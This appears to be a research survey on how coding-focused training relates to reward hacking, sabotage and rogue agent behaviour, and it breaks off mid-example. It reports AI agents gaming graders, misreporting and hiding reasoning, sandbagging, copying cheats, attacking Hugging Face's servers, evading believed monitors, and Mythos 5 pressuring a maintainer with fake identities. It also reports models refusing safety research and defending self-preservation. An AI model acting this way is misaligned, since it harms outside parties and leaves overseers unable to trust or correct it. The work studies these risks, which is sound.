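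A Python programmer can build a list with a one-line comprehension or a longer loop. Suppose one copy of the model believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and it writes comprehensions in 80% of its programs. The other copy believes the reverse and writes them in 30%. The score is the difference, 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model unaffected by either preference would score about zero, and one that followed its users' preferences would have a negative score.

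Percentage points are misleading near the ends of the scale, where a rate has little room to move. The researchers therefore use log-odds for most comparisons, replacing each rate *R* with ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). The gap in the example becomes ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. A rise from 50% to 59% is about 0.4 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had also leaned towards the grader, and this version had learned its role least well.

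The researchers then applied the measure to four checkpoints from a capability-focused o3 training run, again before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and in a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain in two of the other sets they examined closely.

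Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. This is how often each broke its promise:

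| What the copy believed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it read any documents. Learning that the company's leaders insisted on honesty hardly changed that rate, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the checkpoint from breaking its promise. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

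Training a model to cheat also increased the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately used RL on coding tasks to train cheating versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Learned coding tricks can't explain the change, because the documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned and using a comprehension doesn't exploit anything. Together with the RL-only results on the same two starting models, this suggests a model can become more attentive to its grader without turning malicious.

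The o3 trend is limited evidence because it comes from a single training run and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a low score on a new model could mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The analysis doesn't separate RL on code from the rest of the o3 run, so it supports a link between reward-seeking and RL in general, and only indirectly a link with coding.

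### How cheating spreads between agents

Cheating can also reach a model whose training never rewarded it, because agents read and reuse one another's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models to cheat and then gave their code to other agents as reference material for new tasks. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known exploit, passed the exploitable tests and failed a stricter check. With ten reference programs, the agents cheated at these rates:

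| Agent reading the code | Configuration-file cheat | Early-exit cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like ordinary testing equipment that a project might reuse. If so, some of these agents may have been following what they took to be a convention rather than choosing to cheat. Several weaker models rarely copied the cheats, but they may have been unable to, so a low rate doesn't prove good character. GPT-5.5 also cheated more when it could see its failures and try again. With the same ten programs, it used a known cheat in about 25% of cases where its first attempt had failed.

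The trained models' RL had consisted entirely of writing code, but when Hu and colleagues asked them to write plans for other agents, some of the plans also included the cheats. When Llama 3.3 70B worked from such plans and could revise its code, it cheated on up to 41% of problems, compared with none when it worked from an honest model's plans.

Whether a cheat dies out or takes over depends on how it competes with honest work. Suppose each agent learns from *k* programs that passed the tests and passes its own successful programs on to the next agent. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of its *k* references is a cheat, and *u* its chance of passing when none are. While cheats are still rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by roughly:

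*R* = *k*θ / *u*

With five references, a 5% chance of copying and an honest pass rate of 50%, *R* is 0.5, so the share of cheats halves at each step. If harder tasks lower the honest pass rate to 10%, *R* is 2.5 and the cheat spreads. The formula assumes that agents pick their references at random and never invent cheats themselves. In the experiments, the early-exit cheat spread along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive as it spread.

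Vaid's experiments help explain why agents copy cheats. Each problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade cheating. Only 4% of agents that had seen only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen an accepted cheat. Approval was part of the reason, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The rate probably stayed high because the cheat also showed agents the only kind of program that would pass.

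The cheating habit lasted only as long as the conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, where no submission carried a label, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. This kind of spread seems to depend on the agent's context, whereas training changes the model itself.

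Models also responded very differently to seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with an older Claude model copying cheats far more than GPT-5.5 did. Knowing which company made an agent evidently doesn't help much in predicting whether it will copy a cheat.

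Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating if other agents notice them. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted the cheat. The technology site tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind study of agents writing mathematical proofs. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent's exploit spread through a shared library and helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, and some audited the fake proofs or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit.

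Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents lead one another to cheat or whether agents already inclined to cheat find each other. OpenAI's agents exchanged exploits on a message board in July 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

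## Hacking skill and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Copying another agent's cheat takes little skill, but finding a new one can take a lot, especially when the answers or the scoring program are on a computer the agent isn't supposed to reach. A model that is good at breaking into computers has more ways to cheat, so it matters whether training on code also builds that skill.

### Whether a model can learn to code without learning to hack

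Breaking into software usually involves finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use, and finding one is close to ordinary debugging. An exploit is a program or input that uses the fault to make the software do what the attacker wants. Writing one requires knowing how the software uses memory and which defenses surround it, details that a programmer fixing the same fault can mostly ignore. If coding skill can be separated from hacking skill at all, it is probably in exploit writing.

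Anthropic's experience suggests that even exploit writing can come from general training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company limited the model's release in 2026 because it was, in Anthropic's words, "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, wrote on its blog that nobody had explicitly trained the model to do this and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned that the model could both exploit single faults and combine the results into a complete attack.

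Small gains in reliability at each step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack has ten steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, the whole attack works about 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it works about 82% of the time. A general improvement in reliability could therefore look like a sudden jump in hacking skill.

Anthropic's statement is an after-the-fact explanation, though, not an experimental result. A model can also learn about hacking without explicit training, because public code and bug reports describe many vulnerabilities. Epoch AI notes that a common reply to Anthropic's warnings is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That would be consistent with hacking skill arising from general progress at several companies, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5.

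Moonshot came closer to an experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including RL across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data used between pretraining and RL, and to security tasks in the RL. Because anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it, Moonshot removed both before the release, but it kept the general coding tasks.

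Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel. The agent got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
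| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The score rose 57.2 points between Kimi K3 and the unfiltered version, and the removal lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the rise. In log-odds, a better measure for rates this close to 100%, the removal reversed about 27% of the rise. Most of the new skill remained, though the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

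The comparison doesn't establish that ordinary coding practice produced the rest. Both versions had the same general coding tasks, so the test measures the effect of the security material, not of coding. Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant material, and K3.1 Pro inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its RL.

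The released model still codes well. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. A company can therefore remove some hacking skill without ruining a model's coding. Coding scores for the unfiltered version would show how much the removal affected its coding.

Kimi K3 is better evidence that hacking skill can lag behind other skills. It did well on general benchmarks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at writing exploits. The Decoder connects this to an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. A model trained that way would mainly learn the skills shown in those outputs, which might include little hacking. The accusation is unproven, but the gap in scores exists whether or not it is true.

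Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits, but in August 2026 it still escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. OpenAI's agents had done something similar a month earlier, with far more skill.

### The attack

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. It intended them to work separately and without internet access.

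Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, later studied what the agents did. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the other 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with some protections off. These shares of activity don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to take part.

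On July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help on an internal service that other agents used. This grew into a message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), within about four hours agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check, in which a model would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained another way. OpenAI wasn't using that check, but the agents spent the following days trying to defeat it. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. A few gave up their own chance of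 passing to gather information for the group.

This work led agents to attack Hugging Face for its records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and on July 11 they combined these with previously unknown vulnerabilities to run commands on the company's servers. About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They reached dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

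The published accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were trying to understand the scorer, although some were looking for solutions or useful credentials. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the order of events better, since the agents already had a way to produce every flag more than two days before they broke into Hugging Face. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators say that nearly all the agents' effort went into getting the scorer to accept the flags as legitimate. This resembles reward-seeking, because a false belief about their grader determined what the agents did.

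Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then cited its goal as a reason to continue. Another stopped over the same concern, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the board, which it took as permission. A minority of agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

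The agents' tendency to cheat and their hacking skill both contributed to the attack. If they had not tended to cheat, they would have reported that their task was impossible. With little hacking skill, they would probably have stayed inside the test environment even if they tried to cheat. Cooperation added to the effect of both, because agents could use vulnerabilities that others had found.

### What OpenAI found in the model's training

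OpenAI searched millions of records from training and testing and found that the research model had been rewarded for similar behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a vulnerability in this setup, gained access to the original and copied it into its answer. That answer earned a high score, so training reinforced the behavior.

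In another task, which was not a programming problem, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a simulated social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its computer, gave itself administrator control and changed the time directly. This agent also received a reward. OpenAI says that faults like this are hard to eliminate from very large training runs.

During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents also increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Unauthorized communication between agents became more serious, though its overall rate stayed about the same. OpenAI suggests that this communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate through an approved tool.

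The explanation is plausible, since training makes a rewarded shortcut more likely and the July agents used the same kinds of shortcut. But OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". A model that becomes more capable during training will also succeed at more break-ins, so the rising rate could partly reflect skill. To separate the effect of reinforcement from that of skill, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with the faulty tasks fixed and compare the resulting models, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

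The outside investigators couldn't check this explanation either. OpenAI set the dates for their inquiry and agreed on the questions with them. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, the earlier incidents, the effectiveness of safeguards and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had no access to the research model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted.

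The investigators' findings about July have weaknesses too. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule that out. Their findings about the scale of the attack and the sequence of events are fairly secure, because they could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of the transcripts.

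### Other causes

The benchmark was partly to blame. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

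An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that went unsolved. One possible reason is that models had passed some of these tasks another way, since OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag. Impossible tasks do much more to explain why agents looked for help than to explain the attack, because an agent can respond to an impossible task by stopping and saying so.

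OpenAI had also turned off many of its usual protections to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary tests after the incident, it found that the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when agents ran with the harness and instructions it uses in its products. This suggests that the behavior depended strongly on the setting, and that customers were at much less risk than the incident alone would imply. The tests don't explain where the tendency came from, and an instruction to stay within bounds can suppress a tendency without removing it.

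Better supervision could have limited the damage regardless of what the agents had learned. OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't monitoring these tests. Staff also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it.

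The test also required hacking. An agent that has spent hours attacking one program may be quicker to attack another. Wijk and colleagues note that the tasks naturally led agents to look online for other versions of the software and for instructions. However, agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability. Forlini points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt, so readers have to rely on the investigators' description of it.

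Events in May are the best evidence that the hacking test wasn't the whole cause. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it had no internet access, so it tried to break into an internal service to get the files. Four days later, an agent on a similar task left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Nobody had asked either agent to hack anything. The common factors were an impossible task and a persistent model with the skill to look for a way around the obstacle.

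That makes the incident hard to interpret as evidence about specialization. Hacking skill, which overlaps with coding skill, clearly made it worse. But OpenAI had also trained the research model for persistence and cooperation, and some of the behavior it rewarded or observed came from office and web tasks. With less training on code, the model might have had the same tendency to get around a blocked task but been less able to do it.

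## Sabotage of code and research

A model sabotages its assigned work when it deliberately and secretly damages that work while appearing to finish it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, were trying to pass their test. UK AISI lists forms that sabotage could take inside an AI company, such as weakening a safety guardrail, adding a subtle bug to a system that oversees other models, or poisoning a future model's training data.

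### Telling sabotage from other bad work

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a filter that removes examples of cheating from its next model's training data. The agent could fail in several ways:

| What the agent does | What it reports | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks one file format by mistake | The filter is finished | Error |
| Declines the task | It declined, and why | Refusal |
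| Covers half the file formats | Which half is missing | Partial work |
| Recognizes only the examples in the tests | The filter is finished | Reward hacking |
| Lets one kind of cheating through on purpose | The filter is finished | Sabotage |

An honest error, a reward hack and sabotage can look identical from outside, because each can produce a faulty filter that passes its tests, along with a confident report. They differ in the reason for the fault, which is hard to observe, though it sometimes appears in the chain of thought. Otherwise, the best evidence is a pattern over many runs. Honest mistakes should be about equally common whatever the filter is for, so if faults appear mainly in filters that would make the next model easier to control, they are probably deliberate.

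A model that reward hacks is trying to get a high score, so it should cheat less often when the honest solution is easy, whereas a saboteur would damage easy tasks too. The harm can be the same in both cases. For example, if a model writes a filter for detecting cheating that recognizes only the test examples, the filter will miss plenty of cheating whatever the model's motive.

Partial work is harder to classify when the agent doesn't admit to it. Secretly underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, is sabotage under this definition, but running out of ideas is not.

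Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview uses a broader threat model, which covers any case where a model uses its access to tamper with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later. That would include corrupting the results of a team the model wasn't working for.

### Ability, inclination and opportunity

To sabotage its work, a model needs the ability to cause damage that others won't notice, an inclination to do so, and an opportunity created by enough access and weak enough checks. Training on code directly increases the ability. An agent that can repair a large codebase can identify where a small change would have large effects, and long practice against test suites could teach it what tests tend to miss.

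Concealment is a separate skill, though, and coding tests don't obviously train it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of the most capable models inside four AI companies in early 2026. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent. So an agent may be able to write a harmful change long before it can reliably hide one. But it doesn't need to hide every change perfectly, because reviewers miss some of the faults that researchers plant to test them.

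Specialization raises opportunity only indirectly, through the access that companies give to agents that code well.

There is no clear link between specializing a model for coding and its inclination to sabotage. In AISI's reproduction of emergent misalignment, some models that had learned to cheat on code also disrupted a system that monitored them, but the effect varied widely between runs. The sabotage tests that follow can show whether current models are inclined to sabotage, but not whether coding RL caused it, because they don't compare models with different amounts of coding RL.

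### A search for sabotage in simulated research

In April 2026, Kirk, Souly and colleagues published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. They placed four Claude models in simulations where each acted as a research agent inside an AI company. The agent had to complete a whole task, such as adjusting how a future model behaves, without human help. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the tested model's continued operation.

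Another model checked the transcripts for signs of sabotage, and human reviewers attributed everything it flagged to grading errors. The study therefore found no unprompted sabotage. All four tested models sometimes completed only part of a task, but the researchers did not count this as sabotage.

The researchers also tested what the models do when sabotage is already under way. They had a separate model produce realistic sabotage attempts, cut these off at various points, and gave the result to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could expose and correct the damage or actively continue it. UK AISI's summary of the study gives these results:

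| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Continued the sabotage | Hid its reasoning when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5% to 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5% to 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | None found | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers only cases where the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of them, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought while presenting its work as harmless. The cause is unknown. The 65% figure is arguably more worrying than the 7%, because concealment would make sabotage hard to catch in practice.

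A model that continues sabotage wouldn't necessarily start it, because a history of sabotage may work like an instruction. The models also rarely noticed that someone else had written the earlier steps, so they may have continued what looked like their own plan. But the situation could arise in real work, where agents often take over from other agents. If one had begun to damage a project, a company would want the next one to report it.

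### Refusal in the earlier study

The institute had run a smaller version of this evaluation on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage there either. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused to help notably often.

The purpose of the research mattered most. The two models often refused work meant to reduce a model's self-preservation or its tendency to report users to the authorities, and sometimes argued that such behavior was worth keeping. They also objected to taking part in their own training without human oversight. Whether the research would change the tested model or a different one made little difference overall, which is some evidence against a simple motive of self-protection.

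This also happened outside the simulations. One of the institute's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text describing the study's scenarios, and it refused because the research involved deception. In another project, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help only after a researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 still refused.

Refusal slows safety research, but it isn't sabotage, because the researchers know the work hasn't been done and can give it to someone else. Refusal shows that models can have preferences about safety research that conflict with their instructions. A model that had the same preferences but didn't state them would be more dangerous. In the April evaluation, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, and the evaluators found no sign that sabotage had replaced refusal.

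### How much zero cases can rule out

If a model sabotages a fraction *p* of its tasks, and *n* tasks are independent trials, the chance of seeing no sabotage at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/297) ≈ 1.0%

A model that sabotaged one task in a hundred would have about a 5% chance of passing all 297 scenarios. A model that sabotaged one in a thousand would pass 74% of the time, and a company that gave it 10,000 research tasks could expect about ten cases of sabotage. Lowering the upper limit on the sabotage rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a single case.

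Even the 1% limit is probably too low. The scenarios combine a smaller number of purposes and methods, so they aren't fully independent. If they provide only as much information as 100 independent trials, the limit rises to about 3%. The calculation also assumes the graders catch every case. If they catch half, the limit doubles.

But the researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the models, and most research work contains much less temptation, so the rate in ordinary use could be far below 1%.

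The formula doesn't help with a model that sabotages only when it is confident of escaping detection, or only in response to a trigger. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility. Such a model could pass any number of tests, so adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real work. In the earlier study, when the models could reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

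Some of this suspicion comes from unrealistic simulations. To measure how realistic their simulation was, Souly and colleagues took coding tasks that the institute's staff had given Claude Code and reran them in it. They then showed models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

Models did much better at picking out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high, and better simulation can't do much about that. But if agents doing real safety research at an AI company would be just as suspicious, the tests would still predict their behavior there fairly well.

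By April 2026, all the tested models could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked. A model that can do this may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, but Opus 4.7 raised that possibility unprompted unusually often. It was also the only model that never continued sabotage. Its 0% rate might reflect better character or better test recognition, and the study can't separate the two.

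### Agents inside four AI companies

Whether sabotage could succeed depends on where agents work and who checks them. METR's progress summary describes its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full chain of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored agents.

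METR found that agents were doing a significant amount of the companies' engineering. An agent needs no unusual permissions to sabotage code it is assigned to write, because it can already edit that code. The main obstacle to sabotage is review of the agent's work.

The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real cases of harmful behavior, but an agent could disable or fool some of them. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher had access to internal systems and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had an advantage over a real agent, because the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. If they had, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. Current models have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR thinks they would find it very hard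 to get past the monitors in the same way.

The report's main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". For example, the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made it a priority to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

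METR found less hostility than the word "motive" can suggest. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios. It based this judgment largely on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to simulated tests like the UK institute's.

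METR's conclusion does not set an upper limit on the risk of sabotage, because small acts of sabotage would be easier than a rogue deployment, at least for an agent inclined to commit them. A rogue deployment has to keep running unnoticed, whereas sabotage can be a single altered line in an assigned task.

The companies could also influence what the public learned. They could redact private information or leave the study without anyone knowing. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Its assessment ended in mid-March, almost four months before the attack on Hugging Face.

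### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

In July 2026, UK AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' protections against hacking switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

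In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

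The attack was deliberate and concealed, but it wasn't sabotage as defined here. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to work on the open-source project, and it attacked the project to complete the task it did have. It would have been sabotage if the maintainer had asked Mythos 5 for a repair and it had hidden the same code in that repair. The distinction matters because limiting an agent to its assigned task would have prevented this attack but wouldn't stop an agent from sabotaging that task.

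The incident is still evidence that Mythos 5 could prepare harmful code, invent a cover story and revise it under pressure. It wasn't very good at hiding, since a person spotted the code and its unusual network traffic set off an alert.

It was less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking a real person, because it often wrote that the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the summary that periodically replaces an agent's full history during a long task. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise, then let the model continue on a simulated internet.

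Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Yet when they gave it the same summary and asked it directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. For instance, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target, although many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code.

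The researchers then ran 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
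| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same inclination might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs, so they may have improved partly because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the simulated results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

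It isn't known whether heavy training on coding tasks caused this behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favor models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, investigated a separate set of incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It found biased reasoning of this kind in records of RL, but the rate didn't rise over the course of training, which is some evidence against the idea that RL on tasks directly teaches the habit. Adding more environments designed to teach good behavior reduced the rate. Anthropic couldn't identify a definite cause of the behavior.

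Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents had goals beyond the assigned task. It also found that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. According to Anthropic, a new chain-of-thought monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had reasoned that the target was simulated. The same problem would make sabotage harder to identify, because a model that concludes a harmful change is acceptable may state no intent to cause harm in its chain of thought.

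## Research results that no test can check

Tests can check much of what a program is supposed to do, but a research claim such as "this training method makes models more honest" can be false even when all the code behind it works and nobody has sabotaged the project. The researcher may have asked the wrong question, for instance by measuring honesty with a quiz the model has memorized. The comparison may also be unfair, or the researcher may have read too much into accurate numbers.

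### An improvement that is only luck

Suppose that an agent tests whether a small model learns better when it sees easy examples first, and that the order in fact makes no difference. Training is partly random, and a number called the seed controls the randomness. With ordinary training, the model scores 70 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds.

The agent trains the model with the new order on 20 seeds, keeps the best score, and compares it with a single ordinary run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 averages about 71.9, so a new order that has no effect appears to add 1.9 points. All 21 runs are equally likely to score highest, so the new order gets the top score about 95% of the time (20 out of 21).

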